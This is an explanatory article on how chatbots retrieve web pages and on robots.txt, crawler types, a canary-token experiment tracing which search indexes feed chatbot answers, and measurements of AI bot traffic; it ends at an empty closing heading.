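# How chatbots fetch web pages, and what that changed for scraping and for publishers

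## Web scraping, robots.txt and the three ways AI companies use web pages

Web scraping means using a program to collect content from web pages. Search engines and price-comparison sites have relied on it for decades. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use it to gather text for training those models. Since 2023, ChatGPT has also searched the web and opened pages while answering, and competing chatbots now do the same. People who cannot program can now also use tools that collect data for them.

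For website owners, the practical questions are how chatbots get pages, whether a site can still refuse them access, and how much the volume of automated traffic has changed. The answers depend on a few mechanisms, most of them much older than chatbots.

A crawler is a program that visits many pages on its own schedule, usually by following links. It builds either a training set or a search index, which is a stored copy of pages that a search engine or chatbot searches instead of visiting the site. A user-triggered fetcher opens a page when a chatbot user's request calls for it. The first known crawler was the World Wide Web Wanderer, which an MIT undergraduate created in 1993 to measure the web's growth, according to *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025). That paper uses "crawling" for following links and "scraping" for downloading what the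 links lead to, while *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (Seiden, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses "scraping" for any automated retrieval of web content.

### What happens when a program requests a page

A browser and a scraping program get a page in the same way. Each sends the server a request that names the page and carries a user-agent string, the name under which the browser or bot presents itself. The server sends back a three-digit status code and, if all goes well, the page. It then adds a line to its log. An invented entry might look like this:

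```
203.0.113.7  2026-03-14T09:26:53Z  /recipes/bread.html  200  18432  ChatGPT-User/1.0
```

From left to right, these are the internet (IP) address that sent the request, the time, the page, the status code (200 means success), the number of bytes the server sent, and the user-agent string. Real user-agent strings are much longer than the one shown here and can look like a browser's. OpenAI's example string for its search crawler looks like one from Chrome on a Mac, but includes "OAI-SearchBot/1.4" near the end.

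A bot's operator writes that string and can put anything in it. A scraper can pass for an ordinary browser or for another company's bot, and Seiden and colleagues cite several studies that caught scrapers doing so. Any count of bot traffic based on these names can therefore misidentify bots. OpenAI publishes the IP addresses its bots use, so a site can check whether a visitor calling itself GPTBot really comes from OpenAI. This check doesn't help identify a bot that uses a browser's name and an IP address that no company has published.

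A site can refuse a visitor by having its server return an error such as 403, "Forbidden", instead of the page. This is a hard block, enforced by the server or by a security company working for the site. The older and more common method is to ask unwanted visitors to stay away.

### How robots.txt works

The request goes in robots.txt, a text file where a site's owner states which bots may visit which pages. In 1993 and 1994, some robots swamped servers with rapid-fire requests or fetched the same files repeatedly. Others strayed into pages where a visit had side effects, such as casting a vote. Martijn Koster, a Dutch software developer, proposed the file as a remedy, and by 30 June 1994 most robot authors on a specialist mailing list had agreed on a version. Koster (1994) announced it three days later in *ANNOUNCE*, writing that for most robots in operation, support was already in place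 or promised soon. Any server could host the file, and a robot needed only one request to find it. The agreed text, the Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994), states that the standard "is not enforced by anybody".

It stayed informal for 28 years. Google's *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019) complained that developers had come to interpret the rules somewhat differently for want of an official text. In September 2022 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, issued one under the number RFC 9309. In it Koster, Illyes and colleagues (2022), in *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, set out how a crawler should read a file such as this one:

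```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /archive/
Allow: /archive/free/
```

The first line opens a group of rules for GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler for training data. The second closes the whole site to it, because every path begins with a slash. The asterisk in the next group stands for every bot that has no group of its own. Those bots should stay out of any page whose path begins with "/archive/", but the last line lets them into the free part of the archive. A page under "/archive/free/" matches both rules, and the longer match applies, here 14 characters against 9. Pages that match no rule are open.

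A bot with its own group follows only the rules in that group, which surprises site owners. If the owner of this site changed the second line to "Disallow: /drafts/", GPTBot would be allowed to take the whole archive, because the rule protecting the archive is in a different group.

If the file is missing, a crawler may visit everything, as under the 1994 text. The standard also settles cases the older text left open. If a server error prevents the crawler from getting the file, it must assume the whole site is off limits. Crawlers may keep a copy of the file but should not normally rely on it for more than 24 hours, so a new rule can take a day to take effect.

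Formal status did not make robots.txt binding. Koster and colleagues write that its rules "are not a form of access authorization", and they advise anyone who needs protection to put pages behind a login. They add that listing a private path in robots.txt makes the path public. Each bot's operator decides whether to comply, and some comply much less than others.

Many site owners still use robots.txt. In September 2026, *75% of the web uses robots.txt*, a survey by Zyte, which sells scraping services, found the file on 75.8% of 11,100 popular sites. Only 30.7% of the sites named a specific bot, but 66% of newspapers named five or more. By the end of 2023, 48% of the most widely used news sites in ten countries already disallowed OpenAI's bots, according to the Reuters Institute's *How many news websites block AI crawlers*.

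### Training, indexing and fetching for a user

The names in a robots.txt file matter because the large AI companies run separate bots for separate purposes. OpenAI assigns GPTBot to training, OAI-SearchBot to its search index and ChatGPT-User to pages that a user's question calls for. Cloudflare's *Bot reference*, a list kept by a company that handles traffic and security for many websites, sorts the bots of three chatbot makers along the same lines:

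| Use of the page | OpenAI | Anthropic (Claude) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model | GPTBot | ClaudeBot | none listed |
| Building a search index | OAI-SearchBot | Claude-SearchBot | PerplexityBot |
| Answering a user's request | ChatGPT-User | Claude-User | Perplexity-User |

In training, the company feeds the collected text to a model once, long before anyone asks a question. The model therefore has no information about events after its cutoff date. A site that disallows GPTBot today affects only future models. Fox (2026) points out in *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers* that earlier models retain whatever they learned from the site.

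An index works differently because the company keeps replacing its stored copies with newer ones, so pages that a site withdraws drop out. According to OpenAI, sites that opt out of OAI-SearchBot do not appear in ChatGPT's search answers, though bare links to them can still appear. The search and training settings are independent, so a publisher can stay in search and refuse training.

The third use starts with a person typing a question. A language model can only produce text, so it cannot open a page itself. It can write an instruction to search or to open an address, which other software carries out. That software searches an index or sends a fetcher to the live page, then adds the text it finds to the model's input. The model writes its answer from that text and from what it learned in training. This is called retrieval, though some companies call it grounding. It exists because training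 data ends at a cutoff date and because models sometimes state falsehoods with confidence.

The route affects what a site owner can see in the server log and whether robots.txt applies. A live fetch appears in the log when the user asks the question, but an answer from an index adds no entry, because the crawler visited days or weeks earlier. Ten thousand users may read answers drawn from that one visit. GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot follow robots.txt, but OpenAI says the file's rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User because a user initiated the visit.

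Crawler names also do not cleanly separate these uses. If a site admits both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI may crawl it once and use the result for both purposes, so the name in the site's log does not show how the page was used. A chatbot may also draw on another company's index, built by a crawler that the site admitted for different reasons. And since an answer can mix material from training with retrieved text, readers cannot tell from the answer alone which of the two a fact came from.

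### From ChatGPT's launch to agents that log in

ChatGPT had no access to the web when OpenAI released it in November 2022, and its knowledge ended in September 2021, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI gives ChatGPT access to the entire internet*. Most of the later dates below come from OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. The dates for the search feature come from OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search* (2024), and the date for GPTBot comes from the Reuters Institute.

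| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 23 March 2023 | OpenAI announces a browsing plugin and begins admitting users from a waitlist |
| 12 May 2023 | Browsing starts to reach all paying Plus subscribers as a beta |
| 3 July 2023 | OpenAI switches browsing off |
| 7 August 2023 | OpenAI releases GPTBot, with instructions for blocking it |
| 27 September 2023 | Browsing returns for Plus subscribers; it leaves beta on 17 October |
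| 31 October 2024 | ChatGPT search opens to paying subscribers |
| 16 December 2024 | Search opens to everyone with an account |
| 5 February 2025 | Search no longer requires an account |
| 9 July 2026 | OpenAI introduces ChatGPT Work, an agent for long tasks, and announces the end of its Atlas browser |
| 25 August 2026 | ChatGPT Work can complete tasks on some websites that require a login |
| 29 September 2026 | OpenAI introduces "dots", agents that keep working between conversations |

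The interruption of ChatGPT's browsing feature in July 2023 was an early sign of the trouble with publishers. OpenAI explained in a notice that the feature might inadvertently give users the full text of a web page if they asked for it. Lazzaro (2023), in *ChatGPT plugs into the internet's real-time data firehose—again*, wrote more bluntly that the feature had been bypassing paywalls and privacy settings. She dates the first release to June, when browsing reached the mobile app, but the web beta had begun in May.

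The actions a fetch can perform have changed even more than who can start one. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* describes a first browser that found material through Microsoft's Bing search service and could send only GET requests, which ask for a page and submit nothing. OpenAI excluded filling in forms as a safety measure. By August 2026 the company was suggesting that subscribers have ChatGPT Work fill in their passport renewal forms or look up the cost of an X-ray in their insurer's portal. The user supplies the login and the agent then works inside the account, with a confirmation step before consequential actions such as a payment. Rules about which public pages a crawler may copy were not written for agents acting inside a user's account.

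### Two meanings of "democratisation"

People who welcome these tools often say they democratise data collection, which combines two claims that need separate evidence. One is that anyone can now have a web page read and summarised by asking a chatbot. The other is that anyone can now use an AI tool to build a dataset, such as the price of every product in a shop's catalogue, with one row per product and the same columns throughout.

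The first claim is close to fact. Since February 2025, people have been able to have ChatGPT search the web without an account, wherever OpenAI offers the service. The summary may be wrong, though, and Lazzaro warned in 2023 that users would have to check both the claims and the sources.

The second claim requires much more, because building a dataset means finding all the relevant pages, taking the same items from each, and noticing when some are missing. That used to take a programmer. OpenAI launched a code-running tool alongside its first browser, hoping it would "open the benefits of programming to new audiences", but it cut that tool off from the internet. So in the spring of 2023, ChatGPT could read a page or analyse an uploaded file, but it could not run a scraper. A determined user could still have it write one and then run the code on their own computer. By October 2026, Fox was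 describing language models that supply both the connection to another company's content and the code for a database built on it.

The two activities also produce different traffic on a website. A request for a summary leads to one or a few visits, often under a declared name such as ChatGPT-User, or to none if an index holds the answer. Building a dataset may take thousands of visits, and if the code runs on the user's own computer, those visits can come from a home connection under the name of an ordinary browser.

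## Which crawlers feed chatbot answers: an experiment with 20 planted websites

A robots.txt rule against a chatbot company's own bots doesn't stop the chatbot from getting a site's text through another company's search engine, so a site owner who wants to keep that text out of chatbot answers has to know whose crawler collected it. Chatbot companies document how their chatbots get web pages but rarely disclose whose crawler collected a given page. Seiden and colleagues traced this from outside by publishing 20 invented websites, giving every visitor a different set of facts, and checking which set the chatbots repeated.

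### From a question to an answer with links

Chatbots answer many questions without searching the web. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, Claude searches for news, current prices and details that may have changed about people or organisations. It answers directly when asked for settled facts or creative writing. Users can also explicitly ask it to search.

The model writes the search queries, which can be quite different from the user's words. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* describes a biotech researcher asking for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8, a protein. ChatGPT might first send a partner search company the query "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025". After the results come back, it might send a narrower query, "CHS-114 conference 2025", which names a single drug. If ChatGPT has stored that a user is vegan and lives in San Francisco, it may turn a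 question about nearby restaurants into a search for vegan restaurants in that city. According to Anthropic, a single fact usually takes one to three searches, and comparisons usually take ten or more.

These queries go to a search index, which returns addresses and titles, often with short extracts. The choice of index depends on who hosts the model as well as who made it. OpenAI's models search through Bing when Microsoft hosts them, while AWS, Amazon's cloud business, can serve their searches entirely from its own index and stored pages.

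If the extracts don't contain enough information, the model can ask for a whole page, which Fortin (2025), in *URL context tool for Gemini API now generally available*, describes as going beyond search snippets to the page's full content. Even then, the request may not appear in the site's log. Google Cloud's *URL context* says that Google's tool checks Google's index first and contacts the site only if the page is missing there, and that the indexed text may be out of date. Claude's equivalent also keeps copies of what it fetches, so the text may not match the latest version, according to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*. OpenAI's *Web search* describes a "cached" mode, available to developers who build on OpenAI's models, that searches saved web content without going to the live internet.

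A chatbot is more likely to visit a page when the user pastes its address into the chat. In *Developer Experience with AI Coding Agents*, Borysenko (2026) shared addresses with six chatbot services and recorded the requests that reached the server. ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity each made one request per prompt, and Claude made two.

The software sometimes trims the extracts or pages before the model reads them. In newer versions of Anthropic's tools, Claude can write and run a short program that discards irrelevant parts of a page. A fact in the discarded part can't appear in the answer, even though the fetch succeeded.

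In the last step, the chatbot returns the answer with its links. In Google's example, a user asks who won Euro 2024, the European football championship. Gemini searches for "UEFA Euro 2024 winner" and answers that Spain beat England 2–1. Google's software also returns a list that matches parts of the answer to web addresses. The sentence with the result (characters 0 to 56) is matched to Al Jazeera, and the next sentence to UEFA's site. An app can turn that list into clickable links.

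OpenAI offers developers a list of all the pages consulted for an answer, which is often longer than the list of pages cited in it. Both lists give the pages' addresses but don't identify the crawler that collected the text.

### Twenty websites that changed for every visitor

Seiden and colleagues bought 20 .com addresses to find out which crawlers feed chatbot answers, and set up a site on each about a fictional person or company. Each site's text was fixed except for ten facts, such as an artist's birthplace, parents' names and college. The server filled these in with random values, which the researchers called canary tokens. Each visitor got its own set of values and saw the same set on return visits.

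The study counts each combination of a user-agent string and the network that sent the request as one "visitor". A program that used Googlebot's user-agent string but ran on a rented server would count separately from Google's real crawler. Each site had 592 visitors on average, most of them bots.

Suppose the server gave Googlebot a page saying that the artist came from Port Ellery and studied at Harrow Bay College, and gave Bravebot, the crawler of the search engine Brave, a page that named Lowmere and the Easton Institute instead. If a chatbot then answers "Port Ellery" and "Harrow Bay College", its text came from Googlebot's copy, no matter how many companies handled it in between.

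To help the chatbots find the sites, the researchers submitted the sites to Google, Bing and Brave and placed hidden links on four other websites. They used no robots.txt file at first. After two months, they questioned 22 chatbots over March and April 2026. In the first prompt, they named the person or company, requested an internet search, and asked about each planted fact. In the second, they asked whether other versions of the site existed and whether the versions disagreed, hoping to draw out copies from other sources. In one session, ChatGPT gave the artist's birthplace as "Larrymouth" and the parents' names as Briana and Thomas. It reported no discrepancies in reply to the second prompt.

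After this first round, the researchers took ten of the sites offline and gave the other ten a robots.txt file that disallowed every bot. They questioned the chatbots again one and two weeks later. Then they restored all the sites and repeated the questions one and two weeks after that.

The prompts gave a name and a description but no web address, so the experiment tests what happens when a chatbot has to search. It provides little evidence about what happens when a user pastes in a page's address.

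### Why two matching facts are enough

A chatbot that finds nothing may invent a birthplace that happens to match a planted one. Seiden and colleagues therefore count a chatbot as matched to a visitor only if its answers contain at least two of the facts served to that visitor. Formally, they require *T* ≥ 2 and *W* ≥ 1, where *T* is the number of matching facts and *W* is the number of conversations in which they occur. The second condition is redundant because two matching facts must come from at least one conversation.

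The arithmetic shows why one fact would be too few. The smallest list from which the server drew its values had 4,761 entries. If a chatbot picked an entry from that list at random, it would hit the value served to one particular visitor once in 4,761 tries. But with 592 visitors to a site, it would hit *some* visitor's value far more often:

```
one fact matches some visitor:        592 / 4,761           = about 1 in 8
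two facts match the same visitor:     592 / (4,761 × 4,761) = about 1 in 38,000
```

The second figure applies to two specific facts. A chatbot that invented all ten would have 45 pairs that could match by accident, which raises the chance for the site to roughly 1 in 850. This estimate is pessimistic because most lists were longer than the shortest one, and a chance match would usually point to one of the hundreds of obscure visitors, not to Googlebot or Bravebot. Still, it suggests some caution about the weakest results. Two of the browser names that the study links to Solar, a chatbot from Upstage, rest on two facts each, while the matches for the best-known chatbots mostly rest on dozens.

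The researchers also discarded doubtful matches before counting. They excluded all numbers, because a chatbot that mentions its 2024 cutoff date would seem to repeat a planted "2024". They also excluded words that formed part of a longer planted value, and values that the server had accidentally given to two visitors. In the first round, these exclusions removed 928 of 2,325 apparent matches.

### Whose copies the chatbots read

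The method produced results for 18 of the 22 chatbots. The other four, DeepSeek, Hunyuan, GLM and Liquid, returned nothing from the sites and often replied that they could find no such person or company.

The table gives the results for five widely used chatbots. The last two columns list the weeks in which each chatbot still returned planted facts after the researchers closed the sites.

| Chatbot | Visitor whose facts it repeated | Matching facts, first round | Sites offline | Sites closed by robots.txt |
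|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OAI-SearchBot | 68 | weeks 1 and 2 | weeks 1 and 2 |
| Claude | Bravebot | 88 | weeks 1 and 2 | weeks 1 and 2 |
| Gemini | Googlebot | 121 | weeks 1 and 2 | weeks 1 and 2 |
| Grok | Googlebot | 50 | weeks 1 and 2 | weeks 1 and 2 |
| Grok | "Chrome" | 129 | week 1 only | weeks 1 and 2 |
| Perplexity | PerplexityBot | 110 | weeks 1 and 2 | week 1 only |
| Perplexity | Googlebot | 16 | weeks 1 and 2 | week 1 only |

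For all 20 sites, Claude repeated facts from the copy served to Bravebot. None of its answers matched a copy served to any other crawler, including the three bots Anthropic declares as its own. This confirmed the link between Claude's search and Brave that news outlets had already reported in 2025.

Ten of the 18 chatbots returned text that Googlebot, Bingbot or Bravebot had collected. That count includes Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, whose owners run the search engines in question. The other eight depended on a crawler that belonged to a different company, and for several of them, Perplexity and Alibaba's Qwen among them, the researchers found no public document that mentioned Google as a source. (Step-3, a Chinese chatbot, also matched Googlebot, but only in a later round.)

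A scraper could have used Googlebot's name, so the researchers checked which networks the visits came from. All the Googlebot matches came from Google's own network. Brave does not publish its network details, but searching Brave for the planted sites returned facts that the sites had served to visitors from the same network as the matching Bravebot. Seiden and colleagues conclude that the chatbots were reading search engines' results. The planted facts can't show whether the chatbot companies got those results under a contract or by scraping the results pages.

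In ChatGPT's row, only OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI's own index crawler, matched, even though OpenAI acknowledges that it still sends queries to partners. Fortune (2024) reported that ChatGPT's search feature relied on other search engines, including Bing, when it launched. Perhaps a partner supplies the address and OpenAI then reads its own stored copy of the page. The researchers also used a chatbot's programming interface wherever it offered web search, and the app that most people use may draw on other sources. ChatGPT-User, the fetcher that opens pages on a user's behalf, had no matches in the first round, although the researchers explicitly asked for an internet search.

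Six chatbots (Grok, Qwen, Solar, Reka, Baidu's ERNIE and Moonshot AI's Kimi) repeated facts that the sites had served to visitors identifying themselves as ordinary browsers. In the first round, Kimi matched 21 different browser strings, each on a single site, and the researchers infer that it rotates through a long list of them, possibly to avoid detection. They found no declared bot name for Grok, so site owners have no name to put in robots.txt. Perplexity, which faces accusations of disguised crawling, was not among the six.

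### What happened when the sites closed

ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity all continued to describe sites that had been offline for two weeks. Because a chatbot cannot fetch pages from an offline site, any planted fact it returned during those two weeks came from a copy stored by the chatbot company or a search engine.

Some of the copies did disappear while the sites were offline. After the discards, the chatbots returned 461 planted facts from the ten offline sites in the first week and 280 in the second. Two weeks after the sites came back, the chatbots returned 707. An index drops pages that a site withdraws, but in many cases here that took more than two weeks.

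The robots.txt block had much less effect. The chatbots returned 739 facts from those ten sites after one week of the block and 652 after two. Two weeks after the researchers removed the file, the chatbots returned 790. A robots.txt block does not require anyone to delete what they collected earlier.

The robots.txt result is also harder to interpret because the pages remained online. A chatbot that repeated a fact might have used an old copy, or its fetcher might have ignored the file and visited again. Meta's Llama and Amazon's Nova returned facts from the disallowed sites but none from the offline ones. This could mean that they fetched pages live despite robots.txt, or that the companies use stored copies only while a site is up. Seiden and colleagues decline to call any of this a violation.

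The paper counts 12 of the 18 chatbots as returning content under both kinds of closure. Its detailed results point to a thirteenth, Solar, which also repeated planted facts from both groups of sites. Duck.ai, DuckDuckGo's chatbot, was the only one that worked in the first round and then stopped under both kinds of closure. It resumed within a week of the sites' return. The researchers think it probably checks whether a site is available and what its robots.txt file permits before it answers. A fetcher that visits sites live and obeys robots.txt would produce the same results.

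Perplexity's results do not quite fit the main finding. Perplexity still returned facts from the disallowed sites after one week, but after two weeks both PerplexityBot's and Googlebot's versions had disappeared from its answers. The test covered ten sites with one round of questions a week, so this could be a delayed response to the block or chance variation in what Perplexity searched for.

### What a site can refuse

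A publisher that bars a chatbot's own bots may still have its text appear in that chatbot's answers. If a site disallows or hard-blocks ClaudeBot, Claude-SearchBot and Claude-User but stays in Brave's index, Claude can still read Brave's copy. Fox notes that a site gets out of Brave's index by blocking Googlebot, but this also takes it out of Google's search results, which few publishers can do without.

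How a site can opt out depends on the chatbot. The crawler matched to ChatGPT belongs to OpenAI, so a site can refuse it by name without affecting its place in Google Search. Gemini's answers drew on Googlebot, which also feeds Google Search, but Google offers a separate robots.txt name, Google-Extended. A site that disallows this name opts its pages out of training Gemini and grounding answers in the Gemini app, and it keeps its place in Google Search. Seiden and colleagues did not test disallowing Google-Extended alone. For AI features built into a search engine, such as Google's AI Overviews, Fox directs site owners to settings and to tags inside the page. Seiden and colleagues consider it an open question how a site's preferences could stay attached to text that passes through several companies.

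Few small sites have tried even the first step. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) examined the robots.txt files of 569 startups on 7 October 2026. Of these files, 467 mentioned no AI crawler and only 3 blocked an AI search crawler, and all 3 were ambiguous cases.

All the questions came from one American university's network, and a chatbot may use other crawlers elsewhere or for other kinds of content. The 20 sites were new, small and the only source on their subjects. A chatbot asked about a well-known company would have thousands of pages to choose from, so these results don't show how often a newspaper's text would surface through Brave or Google. A missing match is also weak evidence that a chatbot doesn't use a crawler, because the crawler may have collected a page whose planted facts never appeared in an answer.

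The largest gap is that the researchers did not test sites that disallowed bots from their first day. Both closures came after every crawler had had free access for two months. A site closed from the start might never enter the indexes, provided that the crawlers obey its robots.txt file. Kim and colleagues tested whether crawlers obey these files on a different set of websites.

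## How much automated traffic has grown since ChatGPT

Most counts of traffic from AI companies' bots show it growing quickly during 2025, but few go back before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so growth since then is much harder to establish. These bots make up 3% to 13% of traffic on real websites, depending on who is counting. Published estimates of the share from all bots run from about a third to more than half. Bots made up most of the visitors to websites invented by Seiden and colleagues, which people had no reason to visit.

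### Four counts of AI bots

Known Agents sells tools for tracking bots and publishes *The Agentic Web Index*, which combines figures from more than 5,000 sites that use them. According to the index, in August 2026 bots made 35% of all visits, and AI-related bots accounted for 28% of bot traffic.

It is easy to misread the 28% as a share of all visits. The index's list of bot types shows that it isn't. AI search crawlers made up 12.4% of bot traffic, training scrapers 10.9%, assistants that fetch pages for a user 3.8%, and two small AI categories 1.2%, which adds up to 28.3%. Multiplying by the bots' 35% gives shares of all visits:

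```
all AI-related bots:       35% × 28%    = 9.8%
building search indexes:   35% × 12.4%  = 4.3%
training:                  35% × 10.9%  = 3.8%
fetching for a user:       35% × 3.8%   = 1.3%
```

About one visit in ten came from an AI bot, but only about one in 75 came from a program opening a page for a chatbot user.

The data company 51Degrees analysed more than 3 billion website visits over the 12 months to May 2026 and arrived at a higher figure. AI bots made up 13% of sessions, up from 8% a year earlier, according to *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic* (Benjamin, 2026). The article calls this a 62.5% increase in AI bot traffic, but 62.5% is the growth in the bots' share of sessions. If total traffic also grew, the number of AI bot visits rose by more than 62.5%.

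Amazon's bot accounted for 4.1% of sessions and Meta's for 2.9%, together more than half of the AI total. OpenAI's bots accounted for 0.09%. Known Agents' figures imply that ChatGPT-User alone made about 1.2% of visits, more than ten times that share. 51Degrees and Known Agents must be looking at very different sites or recognising bots in different ways. They also define AI bots differently. 51Degrees includes Bing's crawler but leaves out Googlebot, whose visits may serve search or AI, while Known Agents counts both as ordinary search crawlers.

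TollBit charges AI companies for access to publishers' pages. Its report *The Data Acquisition Stack Scraping Your Site* (2026) found that publishers in its network had one AI bot visit for every 200 human visits at the start of 2025, and one for every 31 by the fourth quarter. Some of that change came from a drop in human visits, which fell by 9.4% in the second quarter, according to TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025), and by about 5% between the third and fourth, according to TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn*. Those two declines alone would have raised the ratio of bot to human visits by only 16%, but it rose more than sixfold.

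AI bots made an average of 4.2% of requests for HTML, the file that holds a page's text and structure, across Cloudflare's customers' sites in 2025 (Belson, 2025, *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review*). Googlebot, which Belson counts separately, made another 4.5%. The AI share swung from 2.4% in early April to 6.4% in late June, so those two dates alone don't reliably show how much AI traffic is growing.

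| Count | Sites | Period | AI bots' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known Agents | More than 5,000 client sites | 90 days to August 2026 | 9.8% of visits |
| 51Degrees, in Benjamin | Sites with over 3 billion visits | Year to May 2026 | 13% of sessions |
| TollBit | Publishers in its network | Fourth quarter of 2025 | 3.1% of human and AI bot visits combined |
| Cloudflare, in Belson | Cloudflare customers worldwide | January to 2 December 2025 | 4.2% of HTML requests, without Googlebot |

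Converted to the same scale, Known Agents' figure is one AI bot visit for every 6.6 human visits, and TollBit's is one for every 31. A change within one series can be informative, but the difference between TollBit's 2025 figure and Known Agents' 2026 figure is not a measure of growth.

### Whether bots now outnumber people

Cloudflare also publishes figures for all kinds of bots on its Radar dashboard. According to TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which compiles Radar's data, bots made 30.1% of all requests in the third quarter of 2025 and 35.5% a year later. That is an increase from 43 to 55 bot requests for every 100 requests from people. Nearly all of the increase came after the first quarter of 2026, when the bot share was still 30.5%.

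HUMAN Security, which protects about 1,200 customers against bots, found a similar shift in 2025. Automated traffic grew by more than 23% and human traffic by around 3%, according to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*. In the company's own announcement, *Measuring the AI-Driven Internet*, Edwards (2026) describes automated traffic as "growing eight times faster than human traffic". That is correct, but it sounds more dramatic than the result, which is that the amount of bot traffic per unit of human traffic rose by about 19%.

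On 3 June 2026, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced on X that bot traffic had passed human traffic for the first time. Tom's Hardware's *‘Bots have now passed human traffic online,’ Cloudflare boss laments* (2026) gives the split as 57.5% bots to 42.5% humans. Those percentages cover only requests for HTML. A browser that opens an article also requests its images, fonts and scripts, while a crawler that wants only the text can stop after the HTML file. If one person opens a page with 40 such extra files and one crawler takes only the text, the crawler makes 50% of the HTML requests but only one of the 42 total requests, or about 2%.

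Commentators soon mixed the two measures. FlowingData (2026) compared Prince's announcement with a figure of 30% from nine months earlier and asked whether bots would reach 90% the following year. The 30% matches Radar's figure for all requests at that time, and that figure had risen to only 34.8% by June 2026.

The words "for the first time" don't fit Cloudflare's own HTML data either. People made an average of 43.5% of HTML requests in 2025, according to PPC Land, so bots made more than 56%. In Belson's figures, the human share was about 43% at the start of that year and 47% in early December. If the dashboard sorts visitors the same way as the annual review, the bots' share in June 2026 was almost the same as in January 2025.

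The flyingpenguin blog post *Cloudflare CEO is Lying to You About the Bot Traffic Jump* accuses Prince of choosing the more alarming number to promote Cloudflare's pay-to-crawl product. The post is right that people still made about two-thirds of all requests, but its only evidence of intent is the commercial motive. Rynne Whitnah, an engineer quoted in IBM's *The web's top user?* (2026), objected more mildly that bots have outnumbered people "for quite a long time" and called the change "a bit of a shift, but not a seismic one".

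Other companies' figures for all bots have also changed less than the headlines suggest. *Bots Now Outnumber Humans Online as Chrome Becomes Their Top Disguise* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Thales, a security company, found that bots generated 53% of the traffic it observed in 2025. Its figure for 2024 was 51%. TechnologyChecker says these shares are high because Thales protects the sort of traffic where malicious bots concentrate, such as visits to login and checkout pages.

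On Known Agents' sites, the bots' share of visits has fallen. Known Agents' *2025 Year In Review* put it at about 40% for the year. Known Agents' *AI & Bot Traffic Trends* (2025) gave 38% for November 2025, and Dark Visitors' *Global Bot & LLM Traffic*, published under the company's former name, gave 39% for February 2026. By August it was 35%. AI bots made up 29% of bot traffic in 2025, or nearly 12% of all visits, and that share of all visits has since fallen to just under 10%. New customers could account for some of the decline, since each one changes the mix of sites. The number of AI bot visits may also have grown even as their share fell, if human traffic grew faster.

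### Training crawls, index crawls and user requests

Only user-triggered fetches result directly from people using chatbots. Training crawls depend on when a company wants more text for a model, and index crawls depend on how many pages it wants to keep up to date. These three kinds of traffic followed very different trends on Cloudflare's network in 2025.

Crawling for training produced the most traffic, up to 32 times as much as user-triggered fetching and seven to eight times as much as index crawling. But traffic from the big training crawlers grew unevenly. GPTBot's peaked in June and ended November slightly above its January level. ClaudeBot's doubled in the first half of the year, then fell to about 10% above where it began. Index crawling finished the year almost 10% lower.

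User-triggered fetching started from the smallest volume of the three and grew more than 21-fold between January and early December. (The figure in Belson's summary is "over 15x".) Most of this came from ChatGPT-User, whose traffic peaked at 16 times its level at the start of the year.

Earlier Cloudflare figures show that one crawler's growth is a poor guide to crawling as a whole. Between May 2024 and May 2025, GPTBot's traffic grew by 305% and Googlebot's by 96%, but total crawler traffic grew by only 18%, according to Cloudflare's *From Googlebot to GPTBot* (2025), so other crawlers must have shrunk or stood still. Bytespider, run by TikTok's owner ByteDance, was one that shrank. Its share of AI crawling fell from 14.1% to 2.4%, according to Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap*. The same analysis found that year-on-year growth in crawling slowed from 32% in April 2025 to 4% in July.

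TechRadar reports that between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, training crawls of TollBit's publishers' sites fell by about 15%, while visits from retrieval bots rose by about 33% and those from AI search indexers by 59%. HUMAN Security, by contrast, recorded growth in every category that year. Traffic from training crawlers more than doubled, traffic from scrapers collecting data for immediate use grew sevenfold, and traffic from agents that operate a browser grew nearly 80-fold. Those agents still made up only 1.7% of AI traffic in December.

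HUMAN Security found that AI traffic nearly tripled while all automated traffic grew by 23%. If traffic from conventional bots stayed flat, AI's share of bot traffic must have risen from roughly 12% to roughly 28%. The 28% matches Known Agents' figure, though the two companies have different customers.

TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) cites Cloudflare data showing that, in the third quarter of 2026, 47.6% of AI crawler requests were for training, 8.3% were for search and 3.7% were prompted by chatbot users' questions. Most of the rest came from crawlers with mixed purposes.

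Cloudflare's figure for user-triggered fetchers' share of AI crawling is probably too low. In September, the fetcher that opens pages for Claude's users made 5.7% of all requests from verified bots, meaning bots whose identity Cloudflare has confirmed. That is larger than the share of AI crawling that Cloudflare attributes to all user-triggered fetchers combined, which is possible only if AI crawling exceeds all verified bot traffic. More likely, Cloudflare's split by purpose leaves out some or all of Claude's fetches.

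DataDome, another seller of bot protection, reported that AI agent traffic rose by 41.5% in the third quarter of 2026. Half of the AI bot traffic it saw came from Meta (Pogorelec, 2026, *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*). Meta was also the second-largest operator of verified bots on Cloudflare's network that quarter, with 17.1% of requests. Known Agents classes Meta's busiest bot there, Meta-ExternalAgent, as a training scraper. OpenAI was not the main source of the recent rise, since its share of verified-bot requests fell from 7.8% to 5.6% over the year.

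### Wikimedia's servers

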